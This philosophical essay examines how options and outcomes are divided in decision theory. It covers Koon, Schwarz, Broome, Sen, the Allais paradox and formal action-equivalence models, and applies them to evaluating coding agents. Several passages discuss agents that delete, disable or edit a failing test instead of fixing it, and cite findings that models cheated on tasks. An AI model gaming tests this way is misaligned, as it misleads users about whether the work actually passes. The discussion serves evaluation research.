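The conclusion would apply to every agent without godlike powers, so Koon rejects the claim that an agent's mental state fixes its options. He keeps the ability requirement, because without it the theory could demand that people do things they can't do. The same argument applies to software. Suppose two copies of a coding agent are in identical internal states, but the server running one of them is about to lose power. On Koon's view, that copy has no options and the other does.

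Hedden could make the weaker claim that people are wrong less often about which decisions they can make than about which bodily acts they can perform. Koon doubts even this. We are often wrong about whether we can cross a creek, but we may be wrong less often about which simple movements we can make than about which decisions we can make.

Koon rejects the case for limiting options to decisions, so he allows bodily movements too. He starts from the smallest units over which an agent has conscious control, which in humans are typically individual muscles or mental faculties. An option specifies what every one of these units does over a short interval. Any two options differ in what at least one unit does, so they are mutually exclusive. Options are only as fine-grained as the agent's control, so if people can't choose to move a hand six micrometres rather than seven, these are not two options.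 New options arise when the agent becomes able to change what it is doing.

This proposal needs no information about what the agent wants, and Koon rejects using value to reduce the number of options. One suggestion is to merge all combinations with the same expected utility. He replies that saving five dogs by volunteering at a pound may be as good as saving five by working overtime and donating the money, but the two are clearly different courses of action.

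The drawback is an enormous number of options. Koon admits that a complete list would be too long to write out, and that setting off for Damascus with the left foot is a different option from setting off with the right. For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent would probably be a list of every string of text it could produce. An agent that picked uniformly at random from that list would produce almost nothing but gibberish, so it would hardly ever tamper with a test or fix a bug. A way of dividing options can therefore be free of assumptions about value and still be useless as a random baseline.

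### Schwarz's marksman

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz argues that the requirements conflict even for ordinary agents. He uses Richard Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman aiming at a distant target. The marksman adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle, and he has fine control over how he holds it. In effect, he is choosing between thousands of configurations of his joints. To meet the cover requirement, each configuration must be a separate option.

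These options need descriptions, but a description brief enough to satisfy the certainty requirement is too brief to separate the marksman's choices. "Shoot at the target" contains little that he could be unsure of, but it fits thousands of his possible choices. A description of the exact forces in his joints would single out one choice, but he doesn't know these forces. If somebody offered him a prize for choosing a particular configuration of forces, he would not be irrational for failing to win it.

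Describing the marksman's decisions instead of his movements doesn't help, because "He decides to shoot at the target" is just as unspecific. Schwarz also doubts that anyone can be completely certain of having made a particular decision, or of being able to make it.

Schwarz's solution is to invent new objects for the agent to choose between. He assumes that every choice puts the agent into a control state, an internal state that produces movements, changes of attention or new commitments. He gives each control state X a label, X\*, in the agent's system of probabilities. The label doesn't describe the control state or anything else in the world. He calls these labels "virtual" option propositions.

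For example, a robot might have a motor command that usually moves it left. It might assign a 90% probability to moving left given X\* and a 10% probability to staying put. After a few failures on a slippery floor, it lowers the 90% figure. When the robot chooses, it becomes certain of X\* but not of moving left, so choosing never requires certainty about the outside world. The labels are mutually exclusive by stipulation, and every control state has one, so they also satisfy the cover requirement. The ability requirement remains a problem, because something might stop the agent from reaching a control state. Schwarz sets such cases aside and restricts the theory to agents with full control over their decisions.

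Schwarz notes that this is close to standard practice in artificial intelligence, where a model gives the probability of each new state after each command. It also resembles an action space of nominal actions, which are the actions as an interface lists them. If an agent enters a different control state for each of the three deletion commands, the commands are three options even though they all delete the file. Schwarz's account gives a reason to list them separately, but not to weight them equally in a random baseline.

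Schwarz thinks we can safely use coarser descriptions in practice. "Eat a berry from the shrub" will usually do, because the expected utility hardly depends on exactly how you pick the berry. But this reason for merging options depends on what you care about, and would fail if someone paid you to pick berries with your left hand. It also justifies merging only when we want to know which option is best. An evaluator counting the options would get a different number after merging them.

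Counting options by control states is not enough to test whether an agent's preferences are consistent. Schwarz points out that people have no stable preference between saying "yes" and saying "no", since they say "yes" to cake and "no" to a saucer of mud. Labels for control states have the same problem, so a test of consistency has to translate each choice into the outcomes it would produce in different circumstances. Schwarz suggests doing this by adapting an idea of Lewis's, in which a state of the world specifies how the things the agent cares about depend on its actions. This requires the evaluator to know something about the agent's preferences, which counting options by control states does not. The evaluator also has to limit how finely to describe outcomes, since enough redescription would make any pattern of choices look consistent.

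### Act versions and Professor Procrastinate

How finely a list divides the options can also change which one comes out best. Suppose Ann wants to air a room where a baby is asleep. Opening the window gently would be best, leaving it shut second best, and banging it open worst. If she opened it, she would bang it open. "Open the window" therefore has a worse result than "leave it shut", while "open the window gently" has a better one. Ann can't open the window gently without opening it, so a theory that counts all three as options implies that she should both open it and leave it shut.

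The Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström noticed this problem in the 1960s. Philosophers call it the problem of act versions, because opening a window gently is one version of opening it. A common response is to compare only the most specific acts. Johan Gustafsson objected in 2014 that this can give the wrong answer when someone could intend two successive acts from the start, or intend the first now and the second later, with different results. He proposed comparing combinations of acts that the agent can perform together without performing any others.

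The problem becomes harder when the steps take place at different times. In 1986, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor asks to review a book. He is the best person for the job. If he accepts, nothing will prevent him from writing the review, but he will probably keep putting it off. If he declines, someone else will write an adequate one.

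Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. If he accepts, there is a 10% chance that he writes it.

| Options on the list | Expected utilities | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accept; decline | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1; 5 | Decline |
| Accept and write; accept and don't write; decline | 10; 0; 5 | Accept and write |

In each list, the options are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, and the professor, his beliefs and the values are the same. The only difference is that the longer list splits "accept" in two, which reverses the verdict. With these numbers, both lists would lead to accepting if the professor had more than a 50% chance of writing the review.

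Jackson and Pargetter held that the professor ought to decline because of what he would actually do if he accepted. Their opponents say that he ought to accept because he can accept and write the review, and that his laziness shouldn't excuse him. Hedden's theory favours declining. The professor cannot now write the review next month, so his present options include only decisions. Even if he can decide to accept and write, that decision is worth only 1 if it still leaves a 10% chance of a review.

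Portmore, in *What Are Our Options?*, agrees that which option is best depends on how broadly or narrowly we describe the options. He proposes that an agent's options are the actions, or sets of actions, that are "scrupulously securable" by the agent at the time. Roughly, the professor can secure accepting and writing if, by responding to his reasons as he ought to, he could now form an intention that would lead him to do both, perhaps a firm resolution to write on Friday. If no intention he could form today would get the review written, accepting and writing is not an option, and he should decline.

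This explains why being able to write later is not enough. But whether the professor is responding to his reasons *as he ought to* is a normative question, and Portmore must answer it before he can complete the list of options, whereas Lewis, Koon and Schwarz tried to determine the options by control alone.

A coding agent can face the professor's problem when it disables a test, planning to restore it soon after. An evaluator who scores single commands compares "disable" with "leave alone". One who scores whole plans, or macro-actions, compares "disable and restore", "disable and don't restore" and "leave alone". If the agent often forgets to restore the test, the two evaluators may disagree about whether the agent should have disabled it.

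### Options as mental representations

All of these theories base an agent's options on what it can do or decide. *Options as mentalia*, a paper by Polaris Koi on the 2026 conference programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), instead treats an option as a mental representation of a way of behaving. The representation gives the agent "first-person guidance", and the agent judges that it could behave that way. The account is descriptive, so it concerns the options people choose between, not the ones they ought to consider.

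Koi contrasts this with a common practice in economics. When readers buy best-sellers, an economist may infer that they prefer them to every other book on sale, as if they had chosen from the whole stock. But someone picking a restaurant may not know every restaurant in town. We could allow for this by starting with the options in the world and removing those the person doesn't know about. Koi thinks this still misses some options, because a painter deciding what to paint may imagine something new instead of selecting from possibilities she has found.

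On this account, every agent has a finite set of options, because it can form only finitely many representations. An option can be missing for two reasons. Someone may be unable to imagine becoming a doctor because they lack the information, or they may imagine it clearly but judge that it isn't feasible for a person like them.

To test an artificial agent on this account, a tester would first need evidence that the agent represents courses of behaviour at all. The tester would then need to find out which ones it represented before acting and which of these it thought it could carry out. A list of the agent's tools would not show this. Suppose a coding agent deletes a test without asking the user. The tester could run the task again with a reminder that the agent can ask, and again with an assurance that the user is available to answer. If only the assurance changes what the agent does, it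 may have considered asking and judged it infeasible. If the reminder is enough, the agent may not have considered asking, though a reminder can also hint at what the tester wants. The agent's written reasoning would be useful evidence but might leave out options that it considered.

The count would also vary between agents with the same tools. One agent might represent "get rid of the test" as a single course of action and choose a command without comparing the alternatives, while another might compare all three commands. By Koi's definition, deletion is one option for the first agent and three for the second, so a tester could not use the same random baseline for both. The list of options could also omit things an agent was able to do. If an agent never thought of asking the user, asking would not count as one of its options, even though the tool for it was available throughout.

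## Arguments over whether dividing options requires value judgements

Splitting an option can change which choice looks best, as it did for Professor Procrastinate, and whether a series of choices looks consistent. The simplest test of consistency is transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. This test works only if B is the same option in both comparisons, and philosophers disagree about whether we can determine that without judging what is worth caring about.

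### Maurice's three choices

The British philosopher John Broome gave the standard example in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice chooses between holidays, two at a time:

- Between home and Rome, he chooses home, because cities bore him.
- Between Rome and mountaineering, he chooses Rome, because mountaineering frightens him.
- Between mountaineering and home, he chooses mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly.

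The first two choices imply that Maurice should prefer home to mountaineering, but he prefers mountaineering. His preferences are circular, yet his reasons make sense. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, explains that Maurice regards going to Rome instead of the mountains as cultured, not cowardly, so cowardice matters only in the third choice.

The usual solution is to split "home" into two outcomes. Maurice's ranking is then:

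home without cowardice > Rome > mountaineering > home as a coward

This ranking has no circle, but splitting mountaineering would remove the circle too. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, does this in one version of the story. The ranking is then mountaineering instead of home, home, Rome, and mountaineering instead of Rome. Splitting Rome would also work. Each solution has four outcomes and satisfies transitivity, so we need Maurice's reasons to decide which outcome to split.

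### Why unlimited splitting leaves nothing to forbid

Less sensible people can use the same defence. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only the highest return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he has odd feelings about which shares appear next to each other. If we split Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", Herb's preferences become transitive too.

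Any pattern of choices satisfies transitivity if we label each outcome with the alternative it was offered against. With three outcomes and a strict preference in every pair, there are eight possible patterns, and transitivity forbids the two that are circular. Labelling turns the three outcomes into six, each of which appears in only one choice. Transitivity only constrains choices that share an outcome, so it now allows all eight patterns. With four outcomes, transitivity forbids 40 of the 64 patterns before labelling and none afterwards.

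Broome used this result against a view that he called moderate Humeanism, after the philosopher David Hume. Moderate Humeans hold that no preference is irrational by itself, but that a set of preferences can be irrational if it is inconsistent. In Mamou's reconstruction, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences seem rational but form a circle.
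3. Splitting an outcome removes the circle.
4. If every split is acceptable, transitivity forbids nothing.
5. To avoid this, we must either reject some splits or require people to be indifferent between some of the split outcomes.
6. Both solutions rule out particular preferences as irrational, which a Humean can't accept.
7. So the moderate Humean has to give up either Humeanism or the claim that consistency limits our preferences.

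### Sen's last apple

The economist Amartya Sen raised a similar problem in 1993 about choosing from menus of different sizes. In his example, a dinner guest sees one apple left in the fruit basket. She can take it or take nothing, and out of politeness she takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one.

The guest chooses an apple when a second apple is available but refuses it when the second apple is gone. Her choices violate the contraction property, a form of what economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This property requires that if someone chooses an option from a menu, they still choose it when other options are removed.

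The apple case depends on manners, but people can also learn something from a menu. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses another of Sen's examples, in which a woman would rather have tea at an acquaintance's home than not go. When the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays away. She has learned something about the household from the longer menu, so "tea" no longer means the same thing to her. A coding agent might also draw conclusions from the options it is given. Zhong and colleagues found that some models cheated much less when they could call for a human, and that option may have suggested to the models that the task contained an error.

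In both of Sen's examples, we can restore consistency by describing the options more finely. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" become different options, so the small menu is no longer part of the large one. Baccelli and Mongin object that the contraction property then holds only because it no longer applies. The finer description allows the guest's choices without explaining them.

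They find the same weakness in a more developed theory by the economists Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura, in which a norm first removes the forbidden options from each menu and the agent then chooses from the rest. The theory does help an evaluator who wants to keep their own values out of the description, because they can record that the guest follows a rule against taking the last apple without judging whether the rule is good.

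### Broome's principle

Broome proposes to limit splitting by counting two outcomes as different if and only if some difference between them gives people a rational ground for preferring one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. If staying at home instead of going mountaineering really is cowardly, and this makes staying at home worse, Maurice has a justifier. Herb presumably doesn't, because the other company on offer doesn't affect the return from Fiat shares.

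This principle makes the description of a choice depend on norms. We have to judge whether cowardice is a good reason for a preference before we can say whether Maurice faces three outcomes or four. Broome uses norms to distinguish outcomes, whereas Maher used them to distinguish the actions someone has performed.

The judgement can be difficult. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after turning down a real mountain. We can't decide whether feeling silly is a justifier by checking whether the two outcomes differ in value, because that depends on whether it is rational for Maurice to care about feeling silly. If we accept the feeling as a justifier, it is hard to see why we should reject Herb's dislike of certain pairings, but rejecting it means telling Maurice to ignore something that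 matters to him.

Broome bases his theory on how good outcomes are, not on how much people want them. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objects that such a theory can't guide action, because we can't use facts about which outcome is better in our practical reasoning. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports this objection in discussing Bermúdez's book.

Baccelli and Mongin point out that "rational" in Broome's principle can mean two things. In a thin sense, a choice is rational if it fits the agent's own desires and beliefs. We then only need to suppose that the guest wants to be polite to split the apple outcomes. In a thick sense, the desires themselves need a justification, so we also have to ask whether politeness was appropriate at that dinner.

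"Without normative or preference assumptions" has three readings: the first excludes the evaluator's values, the second excludes the agent's preferences, and the third excludes both. If dividing options requires value judgements in the thick sense, the first reading may be impossible to satisfy, because an evaluator has to rely on their own view of what is good even if there are objective facts about it. If it requires them in the thin sense, the second may be impossible to satisfy. In either case, the third is impossible to satisfy.

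In another version of Broome's limit, we may split outcomes as finely as we like, but rationality requires people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in a justifier. He regards the two versions as essentially the same condition, and for testing consistency they are, but they can produce different counts. Suppose there is no good reason to prefer deleting a test with the shell's remove command to deleting it with a line of Python. The two commands lead to one outcome on the first version, but to two outcomes that a rational agent ranks equally on the second. An evaluator who lists one entry per outcome would therefore get a different random baseline from each version.

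### Dividing outcomes by what the agent cares about

A Humean can reply that we should divide outcomes according to the agent's own concerns. The philosophers Philip Pettit and James Dreier suggested versions of this view, which Baccelli and Mongin state as principles, drawing on Lara Buchak's classification. Under Pettit's principle, two outcomes count as different if and only if they differ in properties that the agent desires or wants to avoid. Under Dreier's, they count as different if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. The two principles should usually give the same result, since the properties an agent desires are its reasons for its preferences.

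Dreier also objects to relying on justifiers. Even if someone could have a good reason for a strange set of preferences, it doesn't follow that this person had it. The guest might have left the last apple because she wasn't paying attention, in which case politeness doesn't make her choices consistent. An evaluator could make the same mistake by excusing a coding agent's inconsistent choices with a reason that played no part in them.

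Dreier proposes a further test to tell genuine consistency from an excuse. Maurice's new ranking puts home without cowardice above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. Nobody can offer him that choice, because staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is the alternative. Dreier thinks that Maurice can still imagine the choice and say what he would prefer. If he would still choose mountaineering, his preferences are inconsistent, so transitivity still rules out some preferences after the split.

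The test has two weaknesses. Filipović points out that Herb could pass it, since he may sincerely prefer Fiat-next-to-Renault to Volkswagen. Passing the test wouldn't make his preferences more sensible. Mamou objects that the tester has to know what to ask. He describes Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers skiing to staying at home, and Rome to skiing, but going to Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home. For her, the outcome that changes with the alternative is Rome, so a question about home without cowardice would be the wrong one to ask her. Dreier could ask about Rome, but only after finding out what she cares about. Otherwise Mauricette would have to consider every outcome combined with every alternative.

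The Humean reply therefore creates a problem for anyone who wants to learn an agent's preferences from its choices, because they must already know the preferences to describe the choices. Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, gives the example of someone who takes an apple instead of a banana. They may prefer apples, want to leave the banana for someone else, or like to take whatever is on the left. To assume nothing about what people value, we have to include all such details in the description of each option. The same option then never comes up twice, so we can't learn anything about later choices from earlier ones.

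Economists often avoid this problem by assuming that people care only about the goods they receive. Schwarz considers that assumption unacceptable when the aim is to find out what someone really values, and knows of no good solution to the problem.

Someone has to decide which details go into the description of an option even if preferences are not treated as mental states. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues for treating the preferences in decision-theoretic models as summaries of choices. One reason is that these models need very detailed preferences, such as one for drinking coffee in the morning when not running late and when there is enough left for a flatmate, and people often make sensible choices without having such detailed attitudes. This approach suits software agents, since nobody has to show that the agent has desires. However,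 Thoma accepts that the description must fit what the agent believes about its options.

An evaluator can reduce the circularity by using one set of choices to settle how outcomes are described and another to test that description. Suppose an agent seems to care whether the user is available to answer questions. The evaluator can add this to the description of the outcomes and check whether the agent's preferences are consistent across new tasks. Labelling each outcome with its alternative would not predict the agent's choices in those tasks. Forced-choice tests, which ask a language model to pick between two described outcomes, also settle the description in advance. Neither method guarantees that the description includes everything the agent cares about.

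### Whether the description is part of decision theory

Mamou thinks that Broome's argument against Humeans fails because it relies on decision theory to determine how outcomes should be listed, which Mamou argues is the task of a separate theory of representation. Decision theory starts from a description of the problem that already includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice may say that the list of three outcomes is complete or that the list of four is, but he can't say both. His preferences are inconsistent on the first list and consistent on the second.

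He gives the example of a well-known experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people chose between programmes to fight a disease that was expected to kill 600 people:

| Wording | Certain result | Gamble | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | Certain result |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | Gamble |

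The numbers of deaths and the probabilities are the same in both rows, so the usual choices look inconsistent. But they are inconsistent only if "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same outcome for the people choosing. To call the choices irrational, we have to assume that these people care only about how many live and die.

Filipović replies that moving the question to another theory doesn't answer it. If Herb's own interests determine what is relevant, his preferences will always be consistent, because the same interests both divide the outcomes and rank them. If something else determines what is relevant, the other theory contains the norms Broome was asking for. In a footnote, he says he sees few differences between these answers and the ones Fumagalli gave in 2020 to the charge that redescription makes decision theory trivial.

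Filipović prefers to stop splitting outcomes and accept that transitivity applies only to some kinds of decision. We might then require transitivity when Herb invests for profit but not when Maurice chooses a holiday. The rule would stay strict where it applies, but we would need a way to decide where it applies, which could bring back the same disagreement about norms.

Moral beliefs make it harder to divide outcomes by what the agent cares about. Suppose a businesswoman thinks it is permissible to open a factory with poor working conditions if the only alternative is to open none. If she could also open one with good conditions, she thinks it would be wrong to open the one with poor conditions but still permissible to open none. She opens the factory with poor conditions when those are the only two options, and opens none when the third is available, which violates the contraction property.

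We could make her consistent by distinguishing "permissibly opening a poor factory" from "wrongly opening a poor factory". Critics reply that this makes it hard to compare her preferences with those of someone who rejects her moral view. A colleague who thinks that opening the poor factory is always permissible would regard "wrongly opening a poor factory" as impossible. An evaluator could use this description without sharing her morality, so it passes the first reading. It fails the second because it depends on her beliefs and preferences.

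### When a fuller redescription fails

Labelling outcomes with their alternatives can make any set of choices transitive. Baccelli and Mongin show that a redescription can fail if it refers to a real feeling and we apply that feeling everywhere it should arise. Their main example is the Allais paradox, named after a French economist. An urn contains 100 numbered balls, and the prizes are in millions of francs:

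| Lottery | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose A over B, because A is certain to pay, and D over C, because C and D are both risky and D could pay much more. This combination violates expected utility theory. A and B pay the same as each other on balls 12–100, as do C and D, so those balls shouldn't affect either choice. On the remaining balls, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D.

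One way to defend the choices is to split the outcome "0" in two. Someone who picks B and draws ball 11 regrets receiving 0, because A would certainly have paid, while someone who picks D and receives 0 has no regret, because they would probably have won nothing anyway. The two zeros are then different outcomes, so the choices no longer break the rule.

Baccelli and Mongin object that this applies regret to only some of the outcomes. Someone who picks A and draws ball 5 should also feel regret, because B would have paid 500. They therefore try a standard rule for avoiding regret. For each ball, regret is the value of the best prize available minus the value of the prize received, and the agent picks the lottery whose largest possible regret is smallest. If u is the utility of a prize, the largest regrets are:

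- for A and for C, u(500) − u(100), on balls 1–10;
- for B and for D, u(100) − u(0), on ball 11.

The two choices involve the same regrets, so an agent who strictly prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. The full account of regret satisfies the rule but doesn't explain Allais's choices.

Disappointment, by contrast, depends on how far the prize falls short of the lottery's average payout, which is 139 for B and 50 for D. Drawing a 0 is therefore more disappointing with B than with D, and a very cautious agent could choose A and D. But then the value of a prize on ball 11 depends on what the other balls would have paid, which breaks the rule that the redescription was supposed to save.

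An evaluator can use this to test a proposed split. If an agent really cares about regret, regret should affect its other choices too. The test requires assumptions about what the agent cares about, so it doesn't meet the second reading, but the evaluator doesn't have to decide whether regret is a good reason.

### Utility functions over whole histories

The same problem arises in arguments about advanced AI. Some people argue that a capable agent will act as if it maximises expected utility, because inconsistent preferences would lead it to waste resources or let others exploit it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, observed that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can depend on the agent's whole history.

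To see why, write a history h as the sequence of everything the agent observes and does: o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, and so on. Let π be the agent's policy, the rule that determines its next action from the history so far. Now define a utility function:

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π would choose at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

The argument has three steps:

1. An agent that follows π produces only histories with a utility of 1, whatever its environment does.
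2. Its expected utility is therefore 1.
3. No history has a utility above 1, so no other policy can do better.

This covers a policy that always picks a definite action. If the agent acts at random, we can give every history the same utility, so any behaviour maximises utility.

The coding agent chooses fixing over asking, asking over editing, and editing over fixing. The utility function U assigns 1 to histories in which the agent chose to fix when it could fix or ask, to ask when it could ask or edit, or to edit when it could edit or fix. A history includes the available alternatives, so this is the same method as labelling Maurice's outcomes. If U could depend only on whether the agent fixed, asked or edited, it would have to satisfy U(fix) > U(ask) > U(edit) > U(fix), which is impossible.

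Dividing outcomes into whole histories meets all three readings of "without normative or preference assumptions", because we don't have to decide which differences matter. But then we can't infer anything about an agent's behaviour from the claim that it maximises utility. To do so, we have to restrict what utility can depend on, and we need a reason for the restriction.

Arguments about exploitation depend on restricting how finely outcomes are described. Suppose Maurice has a ticket to Rome. He pays €1 to stay at home instead, another €1 to go mountaineering, and a third to go to Rome. If the first trip to Rome and the last are the same outcome, he is back where he started but €3 poorer, which philosophers call a money pump. Filipović notes that we can't use money pumps to decide how finely to describe outcomes unless we already assume that the right descriptions are of exchangeable goods.

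The philosophers Adam Bales and Elliott Thornley have both argued that, even with a fixed set of outcomes, an agent may be able to avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility. Thornley's argument concerns agents with incomplete preferences, which don't rank every pair of outcomes. Suppose a coding agent prefers a documented fix to the same fix without documentation, but has no preference between asking the user and either fix. It might swap the documented fix for asking, then swap asking for the undocumented fix, and so end up with a fix it likes less than the one it started with.

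The agent can avoid this by never accepting an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. After giving up the documented fix, it refuses the undocumented one. No utility function over these three outcomes represents its preferences, because the documented fix would need a higher number than the undocumented one, and asking couldn't have the same number as both.

Thornley concludes that no theorem shows that agents must act as expected utility maximisers to avoid strategies that are certain to leave them worse off. Bales also concludes that the argument from avoiding exploitation fails, though he thinks examining it helps us understand how to model advanced AI.

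Their conclusions are compatible with Shah's observation. Like every agent, the agent that refuses the undocumented fix maximises a utility function over whole histories, but it does not maximise one over the three outcomes. Whether it counts as a utility maximiser therefore depends on which set of outcomes is used.

### What the arguments imply for counting options

Most of these arguments are about outcomes. When an agent knows exactly what each option leads to, Baccelli and Mongin see no distinction between options and outcomes. But splitting an outcome can leave the number of options at a single point of choice unchanged. Maurice has two options in each of his three choices, before and after we split "home". The split only raises the number of outcomes we track across the three choices from three to four. An agent choosing at random would still pick mountaineering over home half the time.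 Broome's argument therefore threatens tests of consistency across choices but doesn't affect this random baseline.

When the agent is uncertain, a single option can lead to different outcomes. In one of Schwarz's examples, the apple on offer might be made of wax. Your option is to take the thing that looks like an apple, which gets you an apple if it is real and a piece of wax if it isn't. "Get an apple if it is real and a banana if it is wax" is not one of your options, because no act available to you would have those results. We can work this out from what you are able to do and what might be true, without knowing whether you like apples. We need your preferences only to decide which results to treat as different.

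Value judgements can still enter the count of options if an evaluator merges options that lead to the same outcome. Take the three commands for deleting the failing test, of which only the version-control command also marks the deletion for the next saved version. The evaluator could merge the commands in several ways:

- If outcomes consist only of the files in the working folder, all three commands merge. This is the original list of four, with a random baseline of 50%.
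- Under Broome's principle, the version-control command stays separate if the mark makes it rational to prefer one way of deleting to another. If the other two commands merge, the list has five entries and three are tampering, which gives 60%.
- On the Humean approach, the result depends on whether this particular agent cares about the mark. The baseline is 60% for an agent that cares only about the mark and 50% for one that is indifferent between all three commands.

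An evaluator who keeps all three commands separate, as the interface lists them, doesn't need a rule for merging outcomes but returns to the list of six, with its baseline of 67%.

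## Formal models that merge actions with the same effects

An evaluator can also decide whether the three deletion commands are one option or three by comparing their effects. Two actions are effect-equivalent if they lead to the same results, or to the same probabilities of results, in every circumstance considered. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards by trial and error, use effect equivalence mainly to speed up learning, because an agent that knows two actions are duplicates doesn't have to try both. An evaluator can use their definitions to decide which listed actions to merge.

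### The same result from every state

Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023), in *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, use the simplest rule. Two actions are equivalent if they lead to the same end state from every starting state. If a∗w is the state that results from taking action a in state w, the rule is:

a ~ b if and only if a∗w = b∗w for every state w.

This rule always produces a partition because equivalence here has the three properties that guarantee one. Every action is equivalent to itself. If a is equivalent to b, then b is equivalent to a. If a is equivalent to b and b to c, then all three lead to the same state from any starting point, so a is equivalent to c.

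Dean and colleagues give the example of an agent on a two-by-two grid that wraps around, so moving off the top leads to the bottom. The agent can move up, down, left or right, or do nothing. With only two rows and two columns, up and down lead to the same square, and so do left and right. The five actions therefore form three classes. An agent that picks uniformly among the five actions stays where it is 20% of the time, compared with 33% if it picks uniformly among the three classes. On a three-by-three grid that also wraps around, all five actions lead to different squares, so none merge.

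The rule also requires that equivalent actions be possible in the same states, so the deletion commands may not all be equivalent. All three remove the test from the working folder if the version-control system is tracking it. If the test is untracked, the version-control system's remove command fails, but the shell's command still deletes the file. A model that includes untracked tests must therefore keep these two commands separate, even if the agent never encounters an untracked test.

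### Probabilities, single states and sequences

When results are uncertain, we can merge two actions if, from every state, they have the same probability of leading to each next state: P(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, b) for all s and s′. Suppose a coding agent needs a missing package and can download it from either of two servers. If both servers supply the same package and each responds 70% of the time, the two downloads merge, but they don't if one server responds 80% of the time and the other 70%.

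Asadi, Talebi and colleagues (2019) use a broader definition in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Exploiting State-Action Equivalence*. For each state-action pair, they list the probabilities of the next states from largest to smallest, ignoring which states these are. Two pairs are equivalent if they have the same list and the same average reward. For example, moving up from one square of a grid can be equivalent to moving right from another if neither square is next to a wall.

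An agent that knows these classes can pool what it learns from every pair in a class. Asadi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reward such an agent loses while learning. For S states, A actions and C classes, knowing the classes lowers this bound by a factor of √(SA/C). With 50 states, 4 actions and 8 classes, the factor is √25 = 5.

This definition works well for learning but would be a poor way to count options. An action whose result is certain always has the list 1, 0, 0 and so on, so any two such actions with the same average reward are equivalent. In the earlier model of the failing test, editing and deleting the test always work and earn a reward of 1, so they would belong to one class although they leave different files behind. A fix that was certain to work would also belong to that class. The classes also depend on the reward, and therefore on what the designer wants. Asadi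 and colleagues' algorithm keeps the original actions rather than merging them, and uses the classes only to pool observations.

We can also check whether two actions are equivalent in a single state. If the version-control system is tracking the test, all three deletion commands have the same effect on the folder, regardless of their effects in other states. This comparison suits an evaluator who wants to know what an agent could have done at a particular moment. A benchmark that uses one list of actions throughout needs the comparison across all states. Keshari used both comparisons to measure which actions are equivalent in ProcGen games.

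Johnstone, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *More Efficient Exploration with Symbolic Priors on Action Sequence Equivalences*, extend the idea to sequences of actions. Two sequences are equivalent if they end in the same state. For example, rotating left twice is equivalent to rotating right twice, and opening a door twice is equivalent to opening it once. We can also derive new equivalences from known ones, so opening the door three times is equivalent to opening it once.

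Suppose a robot on an open grid can step forward, rotate left or rotate right. It has nine sequences of two actions but only seven possible results, because two of the sequences turn it around and two leave it as it was. A robot that acts at random will therefore turn around twice as often as it takes two steps forward. Johnstone and colleagues' method merges equivalent sequences and then chooses action probabilities that make the agent visit nearby states as evenly as possible. It improved a standard learning algorithm in several environments, but somebody has to specify in advance which sequences are equivalent.

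Comparing sequences by their end states ignores what happens along the way. Disabling a test and later restoring it leaves the same files as never touching it, so the rule merges the two. But a user who checked the project while the test was disabled would have seen all the tests pass. To distinguish these sequences, the states would have to include what the user saw.

### Cartesian frames

A Cartesian frame is a matrix that shows how an agent's choice and its circumstances together determine what happens. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant introduced the framework in 2020, and Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, present part of it to philosophers. A frame has three components:

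- a set A of options for the agent, which are the rows;
- a set E of possible states of the environment, which are the columns;
- a function that assigns a possible world a·e to each option a and state e, which gives the entries.

The possible worlds come from a set W, which is the outcome set.

Suppose the agent can delete the test with the shell's command, delete it with the version-control command, or leave it alone. The user will later save a new version of the project, including either every change or only the marked ones. As before, only the version-control command marks the deletion. At first, the evaluator records only whether the test is in the working folder:

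| | User saves every change | User saves only marked changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete with the shell | Deleted | Deleted |
| Delete with version control | Deleted | Deleted |
| Leave the test alone | Kept | Kept |

Two rows are duplicates if they have the same entry in every column, and two columns are duplicates if they have the same entry in every row. Merging all the duplicates gives what Garrabrant and colleagues call the biextensional collapse of the frame. In this example, the two ways of deleting the test merge. The columns are also identical, so they merge too, and the result has two rows and one column:

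| | User saves either way |
|---|---|
| Delete the test | Deleted |
| Leave the test alone | Kept |

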